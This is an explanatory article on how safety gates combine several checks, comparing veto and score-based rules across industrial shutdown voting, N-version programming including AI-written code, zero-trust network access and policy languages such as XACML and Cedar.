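# Binary and scored safety gates: when a confident check can override a doubtful one

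## How several safety checks are combined into one decision

A safety gate is a rule that decides whether something may go ahead, such as an action, a file, a message or a person at a door. Chemical plants, fingerprint readers, antivirus programs and AI agents all have safety gates, and many of these gates use more than one test. The tests sometimes disagree, so the designer has to decide how to turn mixed results into a yes or a no. Two gates with the same tests can produce opposite decisions about the same case if they combine the results differently.

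The roadworthiness inspection that many countries require of cars illustrates the parts of a safety decision. Each test is a *check*. Some checks return a verdict, such as whether the brake lights work. Others return a number, such as the depth of the tyre tread, and need a *threshold*, the value at which refusal changes to permission. The *gate* is the rule that turns the results into a certificate or a refusal. It can err by certifying a dangerous car (a *false approval*) or by refusing a sound one (a *false refusal*). Specialists in biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodies, call these errors false acceptance and false rejection. Plant engineers call a false refusal a spurious trip, meaning an unnecessary shutdown. Raising a threshold reduces false approvals but increases false refusals, and only better evidence reduces both.

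In a *binary gate*, each check returns only allow or deny. A *scored gate* combines numbers from several checks and compares the result with a threshold.

### The combining rules

Suppose three checks give probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30 that a case is safe, and the threshold is 0.7 for both a single check and any combined number. The common rules for combining the checks then lead to different decisions.

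| Rule | How it works | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must pass | Every check has to reach the threshold | 2 of 3 pass | Refuse |
| Any may pass | One passing check is enough | 2 of 3 pass | Permit |
| At least m of n | Here, at least 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 pass | Permit |
| Weighted sum | Multiply each score by a weight and add; equal weights give the mean | 0.76 | Permit |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 0.30 | Refuse |
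| Product | Multiply the scores | 0.294 | Refuse |
| Multiplied odds | Turn each score into odds, multiply, turn back | 0.9998 | Permit |

A *conjunctive rule* permits something only if every check passes it, so any one check can block it. Under a *compensatory rule*, a good result on one check can offset a bad result on another, as the two scores of 0.99 do when the scores are averaged.

The two families are more similar in form than their names suggest. Kohli and Jedidi (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, treat "all", "any" and "at least m" as one rule that counts the criteria a case satisfies and compares the count with a required number. If that number is one, any single pass is enough, and if it equals the total number of criteria, each criterion has a veto even though the gate only adds. Summed scores can also allow a veto. In an example from Besanson (2026), *One Gate Is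 Not Enough*, three scores between 0 and 1 must add up to at least 2.5, so a check that returns 0 blocks the action because the other two can add up to at most 2. Whether a sum keeps a veto depends on the threshold relative to the weights.

Taking the minimum score is equivalent to requiring every check to pass, provided all checks have the same threshold. Multiplying the scores is stricter, because the product of scores between 0 and 1 can never exceed the minimum. Several small doubts can therefore add up to a failure. For example, five scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.59, which is below a threshold of 0.7 even though each score is above it.

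Adding a check can make an averaging gate more permissive, which designers may not expect. In the example, the gate allows the action with both confident checks, but without one of them the mean falls to 0.645 and the gate refuses. Besanson proves that adding a check cannot make a conjunctive gate more permissive, provided that no check alters the action while the gate is judging it.

### One question or several requirements

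The last row of the table is the correct answer to one particular question, although it looks like a trick because it turns a strong objection into near certainty.

Suppose three mechanics test the same brakes. Two put the probability that the brakes are sound at 0.99, and the third puts it at 0.30. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite, so the three opinions correspond to odds of 99, 99 and about 0.43. If the brakes were as likely to be bad as good before anyone looked, and the mechanics erred independently of each other, then by Bayes' rule the combined odds are the product of the three, about 4,200 to 1, or a probability of 0.9998. The third mechanic's doubt reduces the odds, which would otherwise be 9,801 to 1, but the other two opinions rightly outweigh it.

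If the three scores instead describe three parts of the car, with brakes at 0.99, steering at 0.99 and tyres at 0.30, the probability that the whole car is sound is their product, 0.294, because good brakes are no evidence about the tyres. Kohli and Jedidi use the same calculation for the chance that an option satisfies every criterion when the criteria are independent. The same three scores mean one dangerous car in 4,200 if they are evidence on one question, but seven in ten if they test separate requirements. The numbers alone don't show which case applies, so the designer has to know. A workable test is whether a perfect result on one check would make a problem flagged by another less likely to be real. If so, there is a case for pooling the scores; otherwise, pooling them makes no sense.

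Even on a single question, the calculation needs more than most gates can supply. The scores must be *calibrated*, meaning that of all the cases scored at 0.99, about 99 in 100 turn out to be safe. The calculation also needs the right starting probability. Suppose 99 cars in 100 have sound brakes and each mechanic has already allowed for this. A score of 0.99 then adds no information, while 0.30 is strong evidence of a fault, and the same rule, applied properly, gives a combined score of 0.30. The calculation also goes wrong if it ignores shared evidence. If the two confident mechanics read the same gauge, only one factor of 99 should be counted, and the combined score drops from 0.9998 to 0.977.

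The threshold for approval also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false approval does 10,000 times the harm of a false refusal, the gate should permit an action only if the probability that it is safe is at least about 0.9999, so 0.9998 is too low. Pooled evidence may therefore outweigh a doubt, but not necessarily in every case.

Both situations arise at once in many gates. Besanson separates hard requirements from preferences. An action has to stay within every limit set by the hard requirements, while a designer may trade preferences against each other when choosing among the actions that meet those limits. A *hybrid rule* follows this division by giving some checks a veto and using scores to decide only among the cases that no check has vetoed.

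### Compensatory and conjunctive choice in decision research

The vocabulary is much older than the software. The marketing researchers Kohli and Jedidi credit the psychologist H. M. Johnson with first drawing attention to conjunctive and "any may pass" rules in 1935, the year he published *Some Neglected Principles in Aptitude-Testing*. The standard example comes from personnel selection. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) describes an applicant for pilot training whose intelligence, however high, cannot make up for poor eyesight.

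In *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, a survey for the RAND Corporation, MacCrimmon (1968) compared the rules using an invented choice among three weapon systems. Two of the systems had nearly equal weighted averages, 6.5 and 6.7, but the first scored only 1.0 on delivery time, while the second scored at least 5.0 on every attribute. MacCrimmon's main objection to adding scores was that it values each attribute separately. A large warhead is worth little on a missile that misses, yet in his sum a system with very high yield and very high accuracy scored only about twice as high as one with very high yield and very low accuracy. He argued that no rescaling of the scores can fix this when attributes depend on each other in this way. When they don't, he considered adding "a very powerful approach".

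He also objected to using the minimum. It ignores every number but the lowest, and he thought it could lead to ludicrous choices in ordinary decisions. He made exceptions for a chain, where every link carries the load at the same time, and for a game against an opponent who will pick whatever is worst for you. A large share of safety gates fit these exceptions. For example, a car is like the chain because it needs its brakes and steering together, and a burglar is like the opponent because he goes for the weakest lock.

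MacCrimmon also noted that an option gets no credit for excellence under minimum standards. The third system in his example dropped out because it missed several standards, although it had the fastest delivery. He advised using minimum standards to narrow the options and then applying a finer method, which is close to what a hybrid rule does.

In a 1970 paper, Einhorn gave the conjunctive model a form that researchers could fit to data. Ogilvie explains that the model uses the logarithms of the attributes, which is equivalent to raising each attribute to a power and multiplying the results, so one value near the bottom of its scale pulls the whole result down. Einhorn expected people to judge this way when a false approval would have serious consequences, such as when choosing a job they would have to live with, and his study of job choices supported this. Ogilvie's own tests gave much weaker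 support. In the first, 92 people rated 40 job applicants based on six numbers each. The additive model generally described their ratings better, and the conjunctive model matched it only when the instructions stressed the consequences of a bad hire. A second experiment did not reproduce that match. People's habits are therefore a poor guide to when a veto is the right rule, but the argument for using one when a false approval would have serious consequences doesn't depend on those habits.

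Past performance may also fail to show which rule is better. Kohli and Jedidi fitted two models to cell measurements from 569 patients with breast lumps. One was a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability. The other diagnosed cancer when at least two of seven warning signs were present. The two fitted the data almost equally well. They then considered a sample with two very reassuring measurements and five alarming ones. The weighted sum gave a 0.16% chance of cancer, while the counting rule gave better than even odds. (Kohli and Jedidi print "exceeds" 0.61, having added two probabilities, but their own formula gives about 0.54.) No patient in the data had that combination, so the data could not show which model was right. Compensatory and conjunctive gates can reach different decisions in mixed cases like this, with strong reassurance on some checks and a strong objection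 on others, and a test set of typical cases will contain few of them.

When people choose among products, compensation (letting a strong attribute make up for a weak one) reflects their preferences. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, a proposal for controlling AI agents, points out that when the attributes are safety conditions, compensation becomes "the mechanism by which a satisfied condition licenses a violated one".

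### Two ways to fail open

A gate *fails open* when it lets through a case that it should have stopped or held. This can happen in two ways. In compensation, one check flags a problem, but the other checks' scores outweigh it. In an outage, a check returns no result because a server is down or a sensor has come loose, and the gate treats the missing result as a pass. A gate that *fails closed* stops or holds the case instead.

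The remedies also differ, since a conjunctive rule deals with compensation but may do nothing for an outage. A veto can be written as "refuse if any check objects" or "permit only if every check approves". These rules are equivalent when every check answers yes or no. If one check gives no answer and the rest approve, the first rule lets the case through and the second stops it. Computer security settled on the second version long ago. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* restate the principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information in computers that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion. In Zabolotnii's rule, each mandatory check returns 1, 0 or "unknown", and the action is released only if every mandatory check returns 1.

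A scored gate also needs a rule for missing scores, and that rule can be easy to overlook in the code. If the doubtful check in the three-score example times out and the program averages the remaining scores, the result is 0.99. If the program counts the missing score as zero, the result is 0.66 and the case fails. During an outage, a scored gate can therefore block a case that a carelessly written veto would let through.

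Refusal can sometimes be unsafe. Electric door locks generally unlock when the power fails so that nobody is trapped inside. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that denying access may no longer be an adequate default when the systems are cars and aircraft. Zabolotnii concedes that a gate that fails closed can do harm by delaying medical care. Somebody has to work out in advance which state is safe for a machine in motion.

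### The arithmetic of a veto

A conjunctive rule passes a case only if every check passes it. For example, a gate might combine five checks for the same hazard, each of which wrongly refuses 2% of safe cases and wrongly passes 10% of unsafe ones. If their errors are independent, an unsafe case gets through with probability 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. A safe case gets through with probability 0.98 to the fifth power, or 0.904, so the gate refuses the other 9.6% of safe cases. In general, when errors are independent, the rate of false refusals is 1 minus the product of the checks' pass rates on safe cases. Voting rules that require fewer checks to pass a case refuse fewer safe cases but let through more unsafe ones.

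| Passes required | Unsafe cases let through | Safe cases refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 0.38% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.008% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | practically none |

On these figures, few designers would require a case to pass all five checks. Requiring only four cuts false refusals by a factor of 25 and still stops more than 99.9% of unsafe cases.

If the five checks test five separate requirements and an unsafe case violates just one of them, only one check can detect the problem. The miss rates no longer multiply, so the conjunctive gate lets through about 9% of such cases, roughly the miss rate of that single check. The 4-of-5 rule lets through 93%, because the other four checks usually pass the case and four passes are enough. A hazard that none of the checks covers gets through under all of these rules.

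Every added check increases false refusals, whatever the check is for. If each check wrongly refuses 2% of safe cases, ten checks together refuse 18% and twenty refuse 33%. To keep the total at 2% with five checks, each could refuse only about 0.4%. The quickest way to reach that rate is to loosen the thresholds, but every check then misses more unsafe cases, so adding vetoes may weaken each one.

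All of these figures assume that the checks' errors are independent. If the five checks rely on one faulty sensor, they can all miss the same unsafe cases, which is called a *common-cause failure*. Together they then let through 10% of unsafe cases, the same as one check would.

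## Emergency shutdown systems in industrial plants

Chemical plants, oil platforms and nuclear reactors have protection systems that shut the process down when a measurement passes a limit, which engineers call a *trip*. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives a typical layout. Three transmitters measure the pressure in a pipeline, a small computer called a logic solver reads them, and either of two valves can stop the flow. When at least two transmitters report 48 bar, the logic solver closes the valves.

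The system converts each reading into a yes-or-no vote before combining the votes. Suppose the pressure is 55 bar, which is above the trip limit, and one of the three transmitters is stuck at zero. The mean of the three readings is about 37 bar, so a gate that averaged them would let the plant keep running. The voting system trips because the fault affects only one vote, and the other two are enough to shut the plant down.

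Under this rule, however, a single transmitter cannot shut down the plant. If one reads 60 bar and the others read 40, the plant keeps running. This is reasonable because all three readings are evidence of whether the same pressure is too high. Pressure and temperature are separate requirements, so plants usually vote within each group of similar sensors and trip if the vote in any group is for a trip. A few groups can be enough even for a nuclear reactor, because a handful of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity measurements show the state of its core (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*).

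### Counting votes to trip

The notation "MooN", read "M out of N", means that M of the N channels must vote to trip before the plant shuts down. A channel is a sensor together with the electronics that turn its reading into a vote. In 1oo2, one vote is enough to trip, so both channels must agree for the plant to keep running. 1oo2 is therefore the conjunctive rule for permission to run, and each channel has a veto. In 2oo2, both channels must vote to trip, so either one can keep the plant running.

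Other engineers count the votes to keep running, which can lead to mistakes. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) describes a "2-of-2 pair" of processors that runs only while both agree, and notes that the pair is 1oo2 in the notation of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. By Ye's conversion, a system that trips on M of N votes keeps running as long as at least N − M + 1 channels do not vote to trip. A 2oo3 system therefore needs two votes either to trip or to keep running.

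### The chance of failing when needed

A channel can fail dangerously without anyone noticing, for example when a transmitter freezes at a normal reading. The fault stays hidden until the next test or the next *demand*, the engineers' term for a moment when the plant needs the trip. Let L be the rate of such failures in one channel and T the time between tests.

If a test leaves a channel as good as new, the probability that the channel has failed by time t after the test is about Lt. This rises from zero to LT over the interval, so the average is LT/2. A 1oo2 pair fails only if both channels have failed, which has probability (Lt)² at time t and averages (LT)²/3. A 2oo2 pair fails if either channel has failed, which doubles the single-channel average to LT. A 2oo3 group fails if any two channels have failed, and each of the three possible pairs contributes (LT)²/3, so the total is (LT)².

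| Voting | Votes to trip | Average probability of failing on demand | If LT = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | The only one | LT/2 | 0.01 |
| 1oo2 | Either of two | (LT)²/3 | 0.00013 |
| 2oo2 | Both | LT | 0.02 |
| 2oo3 | Any two of three | (LT)² | 0.0004 |

An LT of 0.02 means that each channel fails dangerously about once in 50 test intervals. Adding a second channel makes the system 75 times less likely to fail on demand if either channel can trigger a shutdown (1oo2), but twice as likely if both must agree (2oo2).

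Lundteigen and Rausand derive the same four expressions in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, slides for a reliability textbook. They assume that the channels are identical, fail independently and are tested at the same time, and that LT is small. The longer formulas in IEC 61508, which The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) reproduces, also allow for repair time and for faults that the equipment detects itself. Without those two allowances, the standard's 1oo2 formula becomes 2L² × T/2 × T/3, which is (LT)²/3. The 2oo3 formula has a 6 in place of the 2, which gives (LT)².

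A trip needs the logic solver and the valves as well as the sensors. In a worked example from The 61508 Association, the three transmitters contribute 0.00024 to the probability of failure, the logic solver 0.000002 and the two valves 0.00105, so better voting among the sensors would hardly help that plant. Imperfect tests matter more. The shutdown system reduces risk by a factor of 717 if tests find every hidden fault, but only 295 if they miss 10% of transmitter faults, 15% of valve faults and 2% of logic solver faults.

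### Trips without cause

A channel can also fail by voting to trip when nothing is wrong. In a 1oo2 system, either channel's false vote stops the plant, so if each votes falsely at a rate S, the plant trips falsely at a rate 2S. In 2oo2 and 2oo3, a false trip needs a second false vote before technicians have repaired the first channel. If D is the average repair time and the channels are independent, Ye's formulas give false trip rates of 2S²D for 2oo2 and 6S²D for 2oo3. If each channel votes falsely once in ten years and repairs take three days, a 1oo2 system trips falsely every 5 years and a 2oo3 system about every 2,000 years.

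False trips interrupt production and can make a plant less safe. Ye explains that operators who stop trusting a protection system may bypass it, and that each restart gives people a chance to make mistakes. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a 1oo2 pair, in which either device can trigger a shutdown, has an average failure probability of 0.000026 from hidden faults when tested annually. Running the plant with the whole pair disconnected during each month-long repair adds 0.00146, more than fifty times as much. IEC 61511, the process-industry version of IEC 61508, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false trips, but Ye notes that neither standard gives a formula for calculating it.

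### Common-cause failure

A single cause can disable several channels at once, which the calculation so far has ignored. For instance, corrosion can attack identical valves, or a technician can miscalibrate every transmitter in the same way. The usual model assumes that a fraction of each channel's failures, called *beta*, affects all the channels together. These shared failures act like failures of one extra channel that the system needs in order to work, so they add beta × LT/2 to the probability of failing on demand.

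With LT at 0.02 and beta at 10%, the extra term is 0.001. The independent failures of a 1oo2 pair add only about 0.0001, so shared failures make up nine-tenths of the total. Adding the second channel therefore lowers the total by a factor of 9, compared with 75 under the formula that assumes independent failures. Adding a third channel in 1oo3 would lower it only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. The next table applies the same 10% to false trips, for which Ye adds beta × S to the 2oo2 and 2oo3 rates.

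| Voting | Failure on demand, independent | With 10% common cause | False trips, independent | With 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Every 10 years | Every 10 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | Every 5 years | Every 5 years |
| 2oo2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Every 6,000 years | Every 99 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | Every 2,000 years | Every 96 years |

The table shows why 2oo3 is a common compromise. It still trips when necessary if one channel is dead, and a single false vote doesn't trip it. Its probability of failing on demand is only slightly higher here than that of 1oo2, and it trips falsely about a twentieth as often. The table slightly understates 2oo3's probability of failure, because IEC 61508 raises beta by half for three channels that vote this way. With that increase the probability is 0.0018, still less than a fifth of the figure for a single channel.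 The drawback of 2oo3 is having to buy and maintain a third channel.

The result depends heavily on beta, and for years the oil industry had little evidence about its value. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the data handbook then in use. For pressure, level and other process transmitters, the value rose from 6% to 15%, which more than doubles the failure probability of the 1oo2 pair in the example. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, so an average may fit a given plant badly. SINTEF, the Norwegian institute that ran the study, published updated values in the 2021 edition of its *PDS data handbook*.

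Standards are moving from estimating beta towards requiring engineers to look for shared causes. The current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, includes a checklist for estimating beta. The International Electrotechnical Commission's draft of Part 2 of the next edition (IEC, 2025) adds a mandatory annex on common-cause failure analysis, which covers how such failures spread through a design and what could start them. A catalogue entry for the new edition (IEC, 2026) still lists these requirements and gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Hauge and colleagues note that Norwegian petroleum rules already require "sufficient independence" where a plant needs more than one safety barrier.

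### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Separate power supplies and different makes of sensor can reduce shared hardware faults. Shared faults are harder to reduce in software, because copies of one program contain the same mistakes. In the 1970s, researchers proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. If the programs fail independently, the chance that the vote is wrong can be calculated in the same way as for redundant hardware.

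In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before the experiment began. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a well-tested reference program.

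Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent, and in two cases eight failed together. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes. Some overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line, and four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when precision is limited.

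Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, which is enough to make programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but in this example they do so once in 10,000.

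Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of the method, and several of his former students objected. They called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited a UCLA study of six programs in which the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

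Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered around 1990 that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They added that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, since different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA study had never tested whether failures were independent. A NASA group had tested this with 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected independence. The NASA result is the strongest part of the reply because it answers the complaint about method with data. The complaint about size is harder to dismiss, since none of these experiments used industrial-scale software.

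Voting still helped a great deal in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 700 per million for single versions and 40 per million for groups of three. Their failure counts imply that groups of three independent versions would have reached about 1 per million, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate about fortyfold. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify that assumption at the extreme reliability the most critical systems need.

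AI has since made extra versions easier to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. They counted 429 shared failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs from several agents drew the wrong circle around three points, although OpenAI's Codex programs passed every case. Majority votes among three programs cut the average from 387 failures per million to 131, but much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program that caused more than half of the single-version failures. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Votes among three programs achieved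 43% of the improvement possible with independent failures, and less than 30% when all three came from the same model. Using different models helps, but a designer should measure how often the checks fail together before treating them as independent.

### Where stopping is safe

One critic of Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several programs make the same error, because otherwise no wrong answer has a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that if giving no answer counted as success, a program that aborted on every run would be perfectly reliable. Whether giving no answer is acceptable depends on what the machine can do next.

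A 1986 paper describes two systems that each compared the outputs of two programs. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red and the trains stopped. On the Airbus A310, a large enough disagreement disconnected the automatic control of the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wings. The crew could still land safely using backup procedures, but the aircraft, unlike the trains, could not stop and wait for a repair.

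The formulas above treat a missed trip as dangerous and a false trip as a nuisance, which is right only if the machine has a safe state to go to. A false activation in flight can kill people. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, a hazard the design had not addressed. In plant engineers' notation, this was a false trip of a 1oo1 system. Adding a second sensor in a 1oo2 arrangement would have made such activations more likely, while a 2oo2 arrangement would have required both sensors to agree.

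Medicine has the same difficulty, because a gate that prevents an overdose can also block an urgent drug. Bloomfield and Rushby describe designs that fail to a "safe or minimum loss state", which allows for cases where no option is harmless. Even after a reactor trips, it is safe only if the cooling keeps working, because the fuel still produces heat.

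## Deciding who may enter a computer network

Companies used to guard their networks mainly at the edge, so anyone who got inside, including an intruder, could reach much of what was there. *Zero trust*, a term coined by John Kindervag at the research firm Forrester, drops the assumption that insiders are safe. The system checks each request separately, based on the user's identity and recent behaviour and the device's health and location. A *policy engine* makes the decision, and an *enforcement point* in front of the file or program carries it out. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a network can usually fall back to a safe state by refusing a request or holding it until the user gives more proof.

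### Criteria and scores in NIST's guidance

The standard description is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207. It calls the decision rule a trust algorithm and distinguishes two kinds. A criteria-based algorithm is a conjunctive rule that lists the attributes required for each resource and grants access "only if all the criteria are met". A score-based algorithm is a compensatory rule that grants access if a weighted total, which NIST calls a confidence level, exceeds the resource's threshold.

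NIST's guidance gives more reasons for using scores than for using criteria. A system can respond to a low score by letting someone read a file but not change it, instead of refusing access altogether. A score that takes account of the user's history also "adapts to changing factors more quickly than static policies modified by human administrators". The case for criteria is mostly implicit. The people responsible for the data can set minimum requirements for each resource, such as no access from overseas addresses. Rose and colleagues recommend using the user's history where possible, but they do not tell organisations to choose scores over criteria.

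They also mention that the weights may belong to a vendor's proprietary algorithm. A company could then buy a scored gate without knowing which failed checks the other scores can outweigh.

### One laptop under both rules

Suppose an accountant asks to open the payroll records. The password is valid and the request comes from the usual office, but the laptop is missing several months of security patches. The criteria are a valid password, a patched laptop and an address in an approved country. The score uses the invented weights below and a threshold of 0.75. The last column shows a different request, made at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar town in the same country on a fully patched laptop.

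| Check | Weight | Unpatched laptop | Odd request at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Device health | 0.20 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Location | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Behaviour | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total score | | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Decision by score | | Permit | Refuse |
| Decision by criteria | | Refuse | Permit |

The scored gate admits the unpatched laptop even though the device check returns zero, because that check carries only a fifth of the weight. This is hard to defend, because the password, location and behaviour help show whether the user is really the accountant but don't make an unpatched machine safer to connect. Malware on the laptop could also record the password and send requests from the usual office during working hours, so the three reassuring scores depend partly on the laptop being secure.

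The score is good at catching requests that break a user's habits, such as the night-time one. Rose and colleagues give similar examples of an accountant and of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly asks for more than 100. The criteria in the table let the odd request through because none of them covers habits.

This advantage, however, comes partly from using history rather than from adding scores. NIST's guidance treats the use of history as a separate design choice, and an administrator could add a criterion of no more than 100 records a day. But separate criteria cannot combine small doubts. If device health, location and behaviour each score 0.5, and each criterion requires 0.5, the criteria admit the request, even though the weighted total of 0.70 is too low for the scored system to admit it.

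Strict criteria can also lock out legitimate users. A rule requiring the latest patches would exclude the whole staff on the day a manufacturer releases one, because no laptop would have it yet. A criterion therefore needs a grace period, while a score can deduct a little for a patch that is a day overdue and a lot for one six months overdue. Rose and colleagues expect wrong refusals under either method when an organisation first installs it, and they advise planning for a tuning phase.

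### When policy rules conflict

Large organisations seldom keep their access rules in one list. The finance department may let accountants open payroll records, while the security team forbids access from unpatched laptops. These rules conflict when an accountant requests payroll records from an unpatched laptop.

XACML, a standard language for such rules, requires the policy writer to choose a *combining algorithm* to settle conflicts. OASIS (2013), the standards body that publishes it, defines several in version 3.0. Under *deny-overrides*, one rule that denies access is enough to keep the accountant out. Under *permit-overrides*, one rule that permits access is enough to let the accountant in. Under *first-applicable*, the first rule that applies to the request decides, so the result depends on whether finance or security is listed first. None of the standard algorithms uses weights, although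 users can write their own that do. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that extends XACML's model to other data formats, keeps all three of these algorithms.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, does not let customers choose whether denials override permissions in IAM, its system for controlling access to cloud resources. According to AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies*, a statement that denies a request always "trumps" one that allows it, and IAM refuses any request that no statement allows. Cedar, a newer policy language from Amazon, works the same way. AWS has proved with automated reasoning that Cedar refuses requests by default, that its prohibitions override its permissions, and that the order of the policies makes no difference. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, companies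 can also use Cedar to control which tools an AI agent may call.

Under these rules, any one prohibition can block entry, but if none does, a single permission is enough to allow it. Rules that don't apply are ignored, so a prohibition that fails to return a result might fail to block entry.

### Missing attributes and broken rules

In the first two results columns of the next table, one rule permits the request. The first column shows what happens when a prohibition also applies, and the second shows what happens when an error prevents the prohibition from giving a result.

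| Combining rule | Prohibition applies | Prohibition hits an error | No rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | Not applicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Not applicable |
| First-applicable | The earlier rule wins | Permit if the permission comes first, otherwise indeterminate | Not applicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |
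| Cedar | Deny | Allow | Deny |

The names of XACML's two "unless" algorithms are misleading. Deny-unless-permit sounds strict, and it does refuse a request when no rule returns a decision. But it fails open when rules conflict, because a single permission overrides any number of prohibitions. Permit-unless-deny lets any prohibition block a request, but it fails open if an error prevents the prohibition from being evaluated.

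Deny-overrides handles errors more carefully by tracking what a rule that fails could have returned. If it could only have returned Permit, and another rule returns Permit, the result is Permit. If it could have returned Deny, the result is "Indeterminate", and the enforcement point has to decide what to do. OASIS defines a deny-biased enforcement point, which refuses everything except a clear Permit, and a permit-biased one, which allows everything except a clear Deny. A security note in the same standard says that enforcement points must refuse access without an explicit Permit, which contradicts the permit-biased design. Deny-overrides with a deny-biased enforcement point guards against both compensation and errors.

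Even that combination can fail when information is missing. In XACML, a missing attribute makes a rule indeterminate only if the policy writer has marked that attribute as required. By default, a missing attribute matches nothing, so a rule that forbids laptops with the patch status "outdated" will not apply to a laptop that reports no status, and the accountant gets in. OASIS warns of the same problem with a policy that admits everyone except credit risks, because anyone who can hide their credit record, or disable the server that holds it, will be admitted.

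It is safer to permit only laptops whose status is "current". The wording also matters in IAM, where an "equals" condition is normally false when the attribute is missing, while a "not equals" condition is true. A rule that denies laptops whose status is not "current" therefore also blocks a laptop that reports no status.

Cedar treats a missing attribute as an error and skips any policy that produces an error. In an example from Cedar's documentation, one policy lets Jane do anything with a holiday photo, and another forbids anyone but the owner from viewing photos tagged "Private". The photo has that tag, so Cedar refuses Jane's request to view it. If the photo's record had no tag field, the second policy would produce an error, Cedar would skip it, and Jane could view the photo.

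The designers considered refusing whenever a policy fails, but decided against it because an application that works well with 100 policies might then refuse every request over a mistake in the 101st. This is a reasonable worry, though XACML's deny-overrides method avoids about half of the problem. Under that method, a faulty permission does not block the sound ones, but a faulty prohibition that covers every request still does. Cedar returns a list of errors with each decision, so a programmer can make the application refuse when a prohibition has failed, but has to remember to write that step.

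### Vetoes in front of a score

*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experimental system that combines the two approaches. The system uses AI agents to judge requests on a simulated military network. Three *core agents* examine identity, digital certificates and signs of attack. Five *supporting agents* cover matters such as device health, access policy and activity logs. Each agent returns a recommendation, a trust score from 0 to 1 and its own confidence in that score.

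If any core agent recommends denial, the system refuses at once. It also refuses if no core agent responds. Otherwise it calls the supporting agents and takes an average in which each score counts in proportion to the agent's confidence:

T = sum of (confidence × score) ÷ sum of confidences

The system grants access if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network, which is 0.70 in a low-sensitivity zone and 0.85 in a high-sensitivity one.

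In one test case, a drone presented a certificate that another session was already using, which suggested that someone had copied it. The certificate agent found the certificate valid and gave a score of 1.0 with confidence 0.85. The identity agent detected the duplicate, gave a score of 0 with confidence 0.60 and recommended denial. Because of the veto, that recommendation was enough to keep the drone out. Without it, two supporting agents with scores of 1.0 and confidence of 0.80 would have raised the average to 0.80, enough to admit the drone to the low-sensitivity zone.

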